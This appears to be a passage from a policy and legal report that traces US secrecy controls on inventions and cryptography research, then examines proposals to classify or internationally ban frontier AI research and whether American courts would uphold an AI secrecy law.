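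A secrecy order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. The inventor can petition to have it lifted, but the USPTO sends the petition to a defence agency to decide. After that, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order was lifted before the Secretary ruled.

Inventors may claim compensation from the agency that asked for the secrecy order. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. Losses are hard to prove because an inventor who cannot show the invention to customers or investors has little evidence of what they would have paid. One court rejected a claim after trial because the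 damages were speculative. In 2015 two inventors settled with the Air Force for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

According to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, gave a later total of 6,543. Most orders cover work done by or for the government. Hansen said that only 18 new orders in fiscal 2025 fell on private inventors with no government connection. No order is publicly known to cover AI, but some may, because the figures list sponsoring agencies and types of order but not subjects.

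The Act has a large gap because it applies only to people who seek patents. A professor can publish first and, as Nestor points out, still has a year to file in the United States, by which time secrecy would achieve little. An AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret does not file for a patent, so the Act does not apply to that method.

### Davida and Nicolai

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. His university's research foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 the foundation, Davida and a graduate student received a secrecy order by post. The order came with no explanation of why the device mattered to national security, how long the order would last or how to appeal. The university's chancellor protested, newspapers across the country reported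 the story, and the government lifted the order in June.

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in print. He set up a panel of senior staff to check future requests. He also said there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if Davida had simply published in a journal. He was probably trying to reassure academics, but his remark also meant that the government could silence Davida only because he had applied for a patent.

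Carl Nicolai and three partners, who had invented a device to scramble radio conversations, received a secrecy order the same spring. The new panel was divided on their case, and Inman personally decided to request secrecy. He explained that in cases of uncertainty "we should err on the side of national security", the reverse of today's rule for ordinary classification. The agency withdrew this order too, later in 1978, after the inventors complained publicly. By 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on cryptologic inventions more than 40 years old.

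### Inman's case for controls

In 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director, and he followed it with a public speech in January 1979. He argued that the agency had some success in breaking foreign codes, and that if American academics duplicated its methods and published them, the targets would improve their ciphers. Academics might also, he said, stumble on the principles behind the government's own equipment. He thought existing law gave the government too little power to prevent this. According to *Science*, he wanted something like the authority the Atomic Energy Act gives over nuclear information.

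Inman's proposal was narrower than the nuclear law. It would restrict only a "central core" of information likely to cause discernible harm. The government would have to prove its case, perhaps before a special court with security safeguards, and compensate anyone who lost money. He did not want to stop private cryptography, which he thought could benefit the country.

He could not show outsiders the evidence, which weakened his case. He told Congress that he had seen nothing new in the public research so far, and that the agency mainly worried about where the same researchers might be in ten years. The House Committee on Government Operations answered with a story from the Pentagon Papers case. The government's final example of dangerous material was a decoded North Vietnamese message, which a courier brought to a judge's chambers inside several sealed envelopes. A *Washington Post* reporter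 found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings.

Hellman objected instead that secure ciphers were becoming so easy to build that foreign governments would soon have them anyway. The United States was the world's most computerised country, so it had the most to lose from weak encryption. Inman was responsible for protecting American communications as well as reading foreign ones, but in arguing for secrecy he gave much less weight to banks' and private citizens' need for protection.

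### Voluntary review

The Davida affair led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up a Public Cryptography Study Group. It first met in March 1980, with Davida and the NSA's general counsel among its members. Because the NSA would not reveal its evidence, the group had to accept provisionally that public research could harm national security. In May it voted 7 to 1 to examine a system of prior restraint, without committing to recommend one.

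In February 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended voluntary pre-publication review. Authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency would quickly say whether it wanted changes. An advisory committee could consider disagreements. An October 1980 draft gave this committee five members with security clearances, three of them chosen from outside the government by the President's science adviser. Authors would not have to submit their papers, and those who did could ignore the agency's advice. Davida dissented from the recommendation, arguing that researchers should accept no restraints.

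Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, usually while also circulating them to colleagues, and the agency seldom objected. In 1989, however, Xerox submitted a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but the paper had already gone to outside readers. One of them passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Merkle published the ciphers the following year.

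Voluntary review faded without formally ending. It did not apply to foreign authors, and by the early 1980s cryptographers had regular international conferences and their own professional association. An American who waited for the NSA's opinion risked losing credit to someone who published first. Cooperation could also be frustrating. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, had sent the NSA his 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians broke Germany's Enigma machine before the Second World War, and asked for comments within about two weeks. About three months later, someone called to ask him not to publish because "it would hurt us", and gave no further reason.

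The 1980 report of the House Committee on Government Operations supported talks between the NSA and researchers. It found no "shred of evidence" that private ideas about cryptography were born secret, but warned that regulations or agreements could make such ideas born secret without any decision by Congress. It urged the State Department to rewrite the arms regulations to meet the constitutional objections, and told the National Science Foundation to reject NSA involvement in its cryptography grants on security grounds. It also asked the Justice Department to check whether voluntary review was within the NSA's mandate and compatible with the First Amendment. Congress never gave Inman the law he wanted, and the NSA was still relying on requests in 2026, when it sought a pause in AI research on code-breaking.

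### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

Scientists outside cryptography were affected too. Early in 1980 the Commerce Department told Congress that monitoring technical publications would be costly and largely ineffective, because readers seldom master a technology from published data alone. Less than a month later it made the organisers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw their invitations to Soviet, East European and Chinese scientists. The Chinese were already on their way, and the department let them attend, but foreign participants had to promise not to pass on unpublished information to anyone from the Soviet bloc.

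In September 1985, President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which set the general policy that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. Where possible, agencies should decide whether to do so before they award a grant. Officials may not restrict the publication of unclassified results unless a statute provides for it.

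The last exception left the export laws in force. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and expressly distinguishes it from proprietary research and industrial development. The policy therefore covers a university group that publishes a new way to train AI models, but not a company that keeps the same method secret. Because the directive is a presidential policy, a later president can change it without Congress.

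### Export controls and the Bernstein case

In the 1990s the government mainly tried to control encryption products. Americans could use ciphers of any strength domestically, but companies needed a licence to export strong ones. The strength of a well-designed cipher depends largely on the length of its key, because an attacker with no better method must try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles their number. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. The 128-bit keys in some domestic versions allowed 2<sup>88</sup> times as many.

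The rules treated software differently from print. The State Department let anyone export a textbook that contained the source code (the human-readable form of a program) for several ciphers, but refused permission to export a disk containing the same code. In 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's export rules. The new rules largely kept this distinction, and posting source code on the internet could count as exporting it.

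Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the source code and a paper explaining it, and the department said he did. He sued in 1995, and the department then conceded that he could publish the paper. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. She later ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's rules.

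On 6 May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld her judgment by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that source code is protected speech, even though a computer can run it, because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It held that a licence requirement for such speech needs strict safeguards, but this one gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no proper review in court. The majority did not hold that all software is speech, nor did it decide whether the machine-readable code that computers run is protected. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for controlling computers and that few people used it to communicate.

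The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind any court because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The appeals court then sent the case back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. Judge Patel's trial court decisions remain, but other judges may follow or ignore their reasoning, including in a dispute over AI.

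### Did the controls work?

The history of public-key cryptography supports the view that attempts to keep cryptography research secret failed. In 1997 the British government revealed that mathematicians at its signals intelligence agency had discovered the main ideas between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept them secret, but researchers at Stanford and MIT discovered them independently within a few years. Inman's claim that governments had made the discoveries first was therefore right about the most important idea of the period, but secrecy gained them very little time.

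By the late 1990s, foreigners did not need American help with encryption. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted about 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 2000, the American government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians as its new encryption standard. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, which gave ordinary people strong encryption for email, had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for years, then dropped the matter without charges.

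The export rules did more to slow the use of encryption. People around the world used American browsers and operating systems, and few of them replaced the built-in encryption with something stronger. Some companies also sold the weak version in the United States to avoid maintaining two. Intelligence agencies may have gained several years of easier access to foreign communications, though the evidence of how much they learned is secret. Encryption also took longer to spread because computers were slower, few people bought things online before the mid-1990s, and a patent restricted free use of the MIT system in the United States until 2000.

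The delay also made ordinary users less safe. In 1995 a French researcher used computers at work to break the 40-bit encryption of a Netscape browser session in eight days. Many websites still supported the old export ciphers long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different controls. The attempts to restrain publication hardly slowed the mathematics, which was public by 1977. The export rules probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products for some years, because they applied to a few large American companies, and officials could inspect those companies' software.

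## Proposals to classify or restrict AI breakthroughs

Most people who want to keep AI breakthroughs secret worry that China will get them. Others want to keep everyone, including American companies, from using them, because they think the technology could cause human extinction. Both groups cite the nuclear secrets of the 1940s, and both want to control algorithmic insights as well as chips. But a policy that suits one group could defeat the other's purpose.

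### Secrecy to protect a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to follow soon after and to decide any military contest between great powers. Yet American AI companies, he wrote, were protecting their work no better than an ordinary start-up protects its software.

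He thought methods needed protection sooner than model weights did. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, would not have helped China much, because better models were on the way. But researchers were already working out the methods for those later models, and a rival that learned them could use them in every model it trained from then on.

Aschenbrenner also estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. He thought that if American laboratories stayed years ahead and kept their methods secret, their advantage could equal having ten to a hundred times more computing power. By comparison, he guessed that export controls on chips had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. At his rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold one about four, so the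 estimate depends heavily on how far ahead the Americans are.

He accepted that a short conversation could give away a key method, but he still thought companies could keep such secrets. Thousands of employees had access to them in 2024, but probably only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough, and the company could vet those people and watch them closely. He compared them with the staff of trading firms such as Jane Street, who could reveal their employer's whole advantage in an hour but mostly do not. The comparison is encouraging, but trading firms do not usually have to keep out a foreign intelligence service with billions of dollars to spend.

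Aschenbrenner thought only the government could provide enough security against that kind of opponent. The government can vet employees thoroughly, guard data centres like military bases and threaten leakers with prison. He wanted researchers to hold security clearances and work in the sealed rooms that intelligence agencies use. He did not ask for a born-secret law, so his measures would bind people at the leading laboratories but not a professor who discovered the same method independently.

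Others have called for the government to lead AI development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The recommendation covered funding and contracts rather than secrecy. *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consulting company Gladstone AI, examined what a national project would need. It found the country's AI laboratories and data centres badly exposed to spying and sabotage.

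A government programme could keep its own results secret under the ordinary classification rules. Congress would need to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act only if it also wanted to restrict people outside the programme, as the Atomic Energy Commission tried to do with the private centrifuge companies.

### Marc Andreessen's story

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that Biden administration officials had talked of classifying the mathematics behind AI. According to Fortune (2024), he and his business partner Ben Horowitz had told officials that regulating the technology itself, rather than its uses, might mean banning certain kinds of higher mathematics. Andreessen said the officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction",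 a quotation he called "verbatim".

Andreessen told the story again in December 2024 to the journalist Bari Weiss. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), the meetings took place in May 2024 and played a key role in his decision to endorse Donald Trump. In this version the officials said they would classify the mathematics "if we decide we need to", which is less definite than the wording he reported in July, so at least one of the two quotations is inexact.

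No official who attended appears to have confirmed or denied the remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed Andreessen's account of the meetings, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied "True" to the story, the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. But Sacks had not worked for Biden and gave no sign of having attended the meetings.

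Someone may well have told Andreessen something like this, but it is a poor account of nuclear history. In 1948 the Commission released mathematics and most of physics as whole fields. Government laboratories and other countries continued to work on the physics that stayed secret, so it did not vanish. Andreessen said he feared that linear algebra would become a state secret, but university students everywhere learn it from textbooks, so a secrecy law could realistically cover only new techniques that use it.

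The remark, as he reported it, also had little to do with China. The official wanted to end research because it was "leading in a bad direction," which is a worry about the research itself.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop frontier AI research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty for the institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably share human aims, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the agreement and pressure other countries to join.

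Much of the draft concerns computing power. It would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, slightly less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. Training that used between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would require approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would require neither. The owner of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

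Limits on computing power would not last if algorithms continued to improve. Scher and colleagues use the same rate of improvement as Aschenbrenner, a threefold reduction each year in the computing power needed to train a model. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers. A single discovery could have the same effect faster. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed to about a seventh.

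Article VIII therefore restricts research. It covers four kinds of work:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs
- ways of training AI on scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or of evading the limits on computing power
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
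- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft exempts research on particular applications unless it advances general abilities. It encourages exempt work, such as research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

A new international body, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop "prohibited" research everywhere in their territory, including in their own laboratories, and could not fund it, teach it, publish it or help anyone else do it. The division, with a representative from each member country, would answer researchers' questions about borderline cases and could change the definitions as the technology changed. That flexibility is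 probably necessary, but researchers could not rely on the treaty's text to determine whether a project was legal.

A stricter version of the institute's proposal, *Article VIII*, appears on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It adds a fifth category for approaches to AI other than machine learning, and it has no exemption for applications. Its first category covers any improvement to the methods of creating frontier models that makes AI more capable, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, so a training method that only made models cheaper to run could count. Scher and colleagues' wording is narrower, but what it covers would depend heavily on how officials interpreted "significantly" and "dramatically".

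### The nuclear precedent

Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for restricting dangerous information before anyone discloses it. They acknowledge that no court has settled whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. They argue that because private individuals can create Restricted Data by accident, an agency is needed to make everyday decisions about what is restricted. Under their draft, a researcher who inadvertently made a restricted discovery would be in much the same position as a physicist who independently works out a new way to enrich uranium, and each country would set up secure channels for reporting and containing such discoveries.

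In other respects the precedent is a poor fit. The Atomic Energy Act controls who may know about nuclear weapons, but the American government kept designing them. Article VIII forbids the research itself, even by governments. The draft also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led biologists to rule out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. That is closer to the treaty's ban, although the biologists followed voluntary guidelines.

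Scher and colleagues also say that the arms regulations prevented the broader private development and use of cryptography until 1996. This overstates the effect of the regulations, which hardly slowed the research and left Americans free to use strong ciphers at home.

### Looking for forbidden research

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, later examined how governments could check compliance with the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 methods, some ready to use and some that need years of development.

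Governments would rely mainly on spies and informers to find secret projects. They could offer whistleblowers money, anonymity, and asylum for their families. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors could interview researchers and search buildings. Police could run sting operations to catch people willing to join an illegal project or rent chips to one.

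Known AI companies would have to accept closer supervision. An AI system could read all their code and report any new training method without showing the code to inspectors. Human auditors could work in the companies full time, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication; Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act for these measures. Inspectors could also review the code of any training run on monitored chips, so a secret project that discovered a better method would have trouble using it on a large scale.

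Officials would have fairly few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier work. The draft would let officials track the jobs of people who used to do restricted research. As a precedent, it cites a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects.

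Chips are a bigger problem. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to produce about half of the innovations. That is less than half of what the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find every such group of chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve the best models will usually need more chips eventually, which makes these researchers easier to catch.

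Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and it will get harder as AI systems learn to do research themselves. A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might talk. Once AI can do the work, the project may need only computing power. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for surveillance and political repression.

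### The argument in four steps

The case for secrecy and the case for a ban share four premises:

1. Algorithmic insights make a large difference to what AI can do.
2. Someone can recognise the important insights before they spread.
3. Companies or governments can contain them.
4. Containing them is worth the cost.

Few people dispute that insights matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But they add that a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A well-equipped Chinese company could use it immediately, while a small terrorist group might have to find a buyer.

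Recognising an important insight in advance is much harder. The paper that introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. An official applying Article VIII at the time might have exempted it as research on a specific application. Scher accepts that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. This is less of a problem for a company protecting its lead, because it can keep everything secret and release what turns out to be harmless. A treaty with the same approach would have to ban most AI research.

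The two groups also need containment to last for different lengths of time. A government that wants to stay ahead benefits from any delay, so keeping a secret for a year may be worth the trouble. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence needs the restrictions to work in every country, perhaps for decades, and one independent discovery could defeat them.

The groups also differ in what they would give up. A country protecting its lead accepts slower research and less openness so that it can use the results first. Scher and colleagues would give up the results, including beneficial ones, for as long as the danger lasts. Aschenbrenner also wants time for safety work and hopes a lead of one or two years would provide it, while Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might be too short.

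Aschenbrenner and Scher and colleagues disagree most sharply about China. Under the draft treaty, the technical body that oversees compliance would share everything it learned with both the American and Chinese governments, including what it learned from reviewing controlled research, which is some of the information Aschenbrenner most wants to keep from China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A purely American secrecy law would therefore do little to prevent superintelligence, even if everyone obeyed it.

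### What companies can do without a law

AI companies do not need Congress's permission to keep their own secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, which give an idea of how far companies could go. Each level adds to the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers, with their maximum budget for one operation | Examples of measures | Effect on the company's work |
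|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs ($1,000) | Software that detects intruders | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets ($10,000) | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups ($1 million) and disloyal employees | No personal devices for AI research; code names; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff | Noticeable |
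| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies ($10 million) | Networks with no outside connection; rooms shielded against radio signals; compulsory holidays; a duty to report relationships | Likely to reshape the organisation |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states ($1 billion) | Staff with security clearances; no remote work; living quarters on site | Severe limits on how people work |

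Compulsory holidays can help expose spies, because whoever covers their job may discover what they were doing. Companies at level 4 would also plant false information to trace leaks to their source. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments. This would particularly hamper AI research, where researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

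Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the dollar cost of the defences. The twenty experts they consulted largely agreed about the first two levels and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about physical security. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of the experts with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against foreign states. Even level 5 could only "plausibly" stop the most determined state. Secure buildings and staff with security clearances also take years to arrange.

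Criminal law already gives companies some protection. In January 2026 prosecutors won the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The defendant, Linwei Ding, had taken large amounts of confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding copied material into a notes application and turned it into PDF files to avoid detection. The Act punishes the theft of trade secrets, but it does not stop a company from publishing its own methods or a researcher from working them out independently.

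Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the senators that state employment law may discourage the intensive vetting and monitoring that companies need to catch insider threats. Congress could remove such obstacles without classifying anything.

### Secrecy and public knowledge

Aschenbrenner noted that by 2024 the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their main algorithmic advances. They have commercial reasons for secrecy, but it can also hide information that governments and the public need.

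In her April 2026 testimony, Toner warned that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information about risks. Companies currently decide for themselves what to reveal about how fast AI is advancing, and when. She wanted them to disclose information such as safety test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, and how far AI is automating their research. She argued that this information overlaps very little with trade secrets about how to build a model.

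Her argument works well for test results. Information about automation is harder to separate from trade secrets, because details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help a competitor do the same. Toner suggested letting an outside auditor examine sensitive material in confidence, for example at the company's offices under a nondisclosure agreement. The public would then have to accept the auditor's conclusion without seeing all the evidence. A classification law would make this problem worse if auditors needed a clearance to see the material and official approval to publish their findings.

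### Objections to secrecy as a way to stay ahead

Toner told senators at a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology that Chinese AI scientists and engineers were "genuinely innovative", and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their progress rested solely on stealing. A law that keeps American methods secret would not stop Chinese researchers from inventing their own.

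Classifying research would also do little about distillation, in which a developer collects a rival model's answers and uses them to train its own. The developer needs only an account, not inside knowledge of how the rival model works. Toner cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, which Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so quickly.

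Supporters of secrecy can reply that it does not have to stop every route to be worthwhile. Toner herself urged Congress to press companies on security, and described how an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about its methods. Her evidence is a reason to expect less from secrecy and to prefer better security at the companies to a broad law that also restricts outsiders.

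In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, and that keeping them secret could put the laboratories years ahead. That period is now over, and nobody has shown publicly how much leaked. Scher and colleagues estimated the gap at six months in 2025, much shorter than the lead Aschenbrenner had in mind. If methods improve threefold each year, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much computing power, well short of his tenfold minimum. He could answer that the gap is short because the secrets leaked, but it would also be short if capable Chinese researchers had found the methods themselves.

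Strict security would also slow American research. Aschenbrenner replied that it is better to advance at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the results than to advance at full speed and have everything stolen. This comparison assumes that security stops every leak and that without it everything leaks at once. If rivals can discover many of the same methods themselves, the United States could slow down and still lose most of its lead. His better argument for making security compulsory is that a company that adopts it alone falls behind competitors that do not. A common rule would remove that disadvantage within the United States.

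The United States could also lose some of its best researchers under a clearance system, since clearances normally go only to American citizens. Toner stressed the "enormous contributions" of foreign nationals to American AI. She wanted a way to keep particular people away from particular secrets without excluding everyone born abroad.

### Objections to a ban on research

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their plan could give governments dangerous powers. Under the plan, officials from the United States and China would interview scientists, monitor their employment and place auditors in laboratories. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might extend the law on crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at humanity's expense.

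They reply that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company, perhaps with government help, to build superintelligence that one to ten people would control. Whether this justifies the treaty depends on how likely superintelligence is in the near future. If it is decades away, governments would take on these powers long before they needed them.

The ban could also interfere with safety research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both much more useful and better aligned with what people want. Article VIII would probably have restricted this technique as an improvement in training. The Research Controls division could allow such work as controlled research, but it would have to weigh the safety benefits against the capability gains before anyone knew the results. Wrongly refusing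 a project would slow down the safety research that the pause is supposed to make time for.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, as some critics prefer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and because waiting makes enforcement harder. Before a dangerous model exists, inspectors only have to prevent certain kinds of training. Afterwards, they would also have to control how people use the model. Running a model takes fewer chips than training one and is harder to monitor.

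By the same reasoning, the treaty may already be becoming less effective. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could undermine it. In 2026 Scher noted that the leading companies were working to automate their own engineers' and researchers' jobs, although people were still important to the process. As AI systems become able to do more of this work, governments can achieve less by monitoring a few thousand human experts.

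The political obstacles are at least as large. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is willing to sign such an agreement, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Even if both signed, Congress would have to pass a law forbidding Americans to teach or publish certain ideas about AI, and the courts would have to decide whether the First Amendment allows it.

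## Whether American courts would uphold an AI secrecy law

Congress has never passed a born-secret law for AI, so any judgment about one depends on how it is worded. A version modelled on the definition of Restricted Data might read:

> "Restricted AI Data" means all data concerning methods that materially improve the training of frontier AI models, except data that the Secretary of Energy has declassified.

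If Congress also copied the Atomic Energy Act's enforcement rules, it would be a crime to disclose such data with reason to believe that the disclosure would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Attorney General could also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. A company that invented a cheaper way to train models would have to keep it secret, and so would a professor who developed the same method using a university computer.

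In 2025, Mark and Scher examined laws that would classify AI research or license AI models, and concluded that the Constitution would limit such laws without ruling them out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, credits the analysis mainly to Alex Mark on its page *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025). The institute calls the work a starting point rather than the final word because the subject is outside its team's expertise.

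### Why Congress would have to act

No agency could impose this rule under existing law. The President's classification order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, and the Atomic Energy Act applies only to nuclear matters. Mark and Scher looked for another source of authority and found none. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can publish standards for AI but cannot punish anyone who ignores them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defence orders ahead of private ones, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. President Joe Biden relied on it for his 2023 order on AI, which nobody challenged in court before it was revoked. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence, and a ban on publishing a training method would not do that.

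Judges are also wary of finding large powers in vague laws. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that the Clean Air Act did not let regulators push power companies from coal towards other sources of energy.

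The Court returned to the subject in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that allows the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency, and six justices held that the law did not authorise the tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency laws and still applies when foreign affairs are involved. Only two justices joined that part of his opinion, and the other three in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine may matter less in future than it once seemed to.

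That split would not help an agency much. All six justices refused to read an enormous new power into one general verb, and a President who claimed that an emergency law allowed him or her to classify private research would face the same objection. The claim would be most likely to succeed during a war. The three dissenters stressed the President's broad authority in foreign affairs, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) notes that Roberts and the two justices who joined him recognised that wartime could be different.

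The hypothetical law would remove most of this difficulty because it names the information it covers. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must interpret laws themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. A judge would therefore make the final decision on whether a method "materially" improves training.

### Which parts of AI are speech

Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat training algorithms as protected speech because engineers write them in programming languages that other engineers can read, discuss and refine. The Ninth Circuit accepted similar reasoning in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case but later withdrew its opinion. Another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons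 for restricting it.

The hypothetical law would apply to much more than code. "All data concerning methods" includes journal articles, lectures and conversations. A lecture does not run on a computer as code does, so the government could not defend a ban on lectures by calling them tools.

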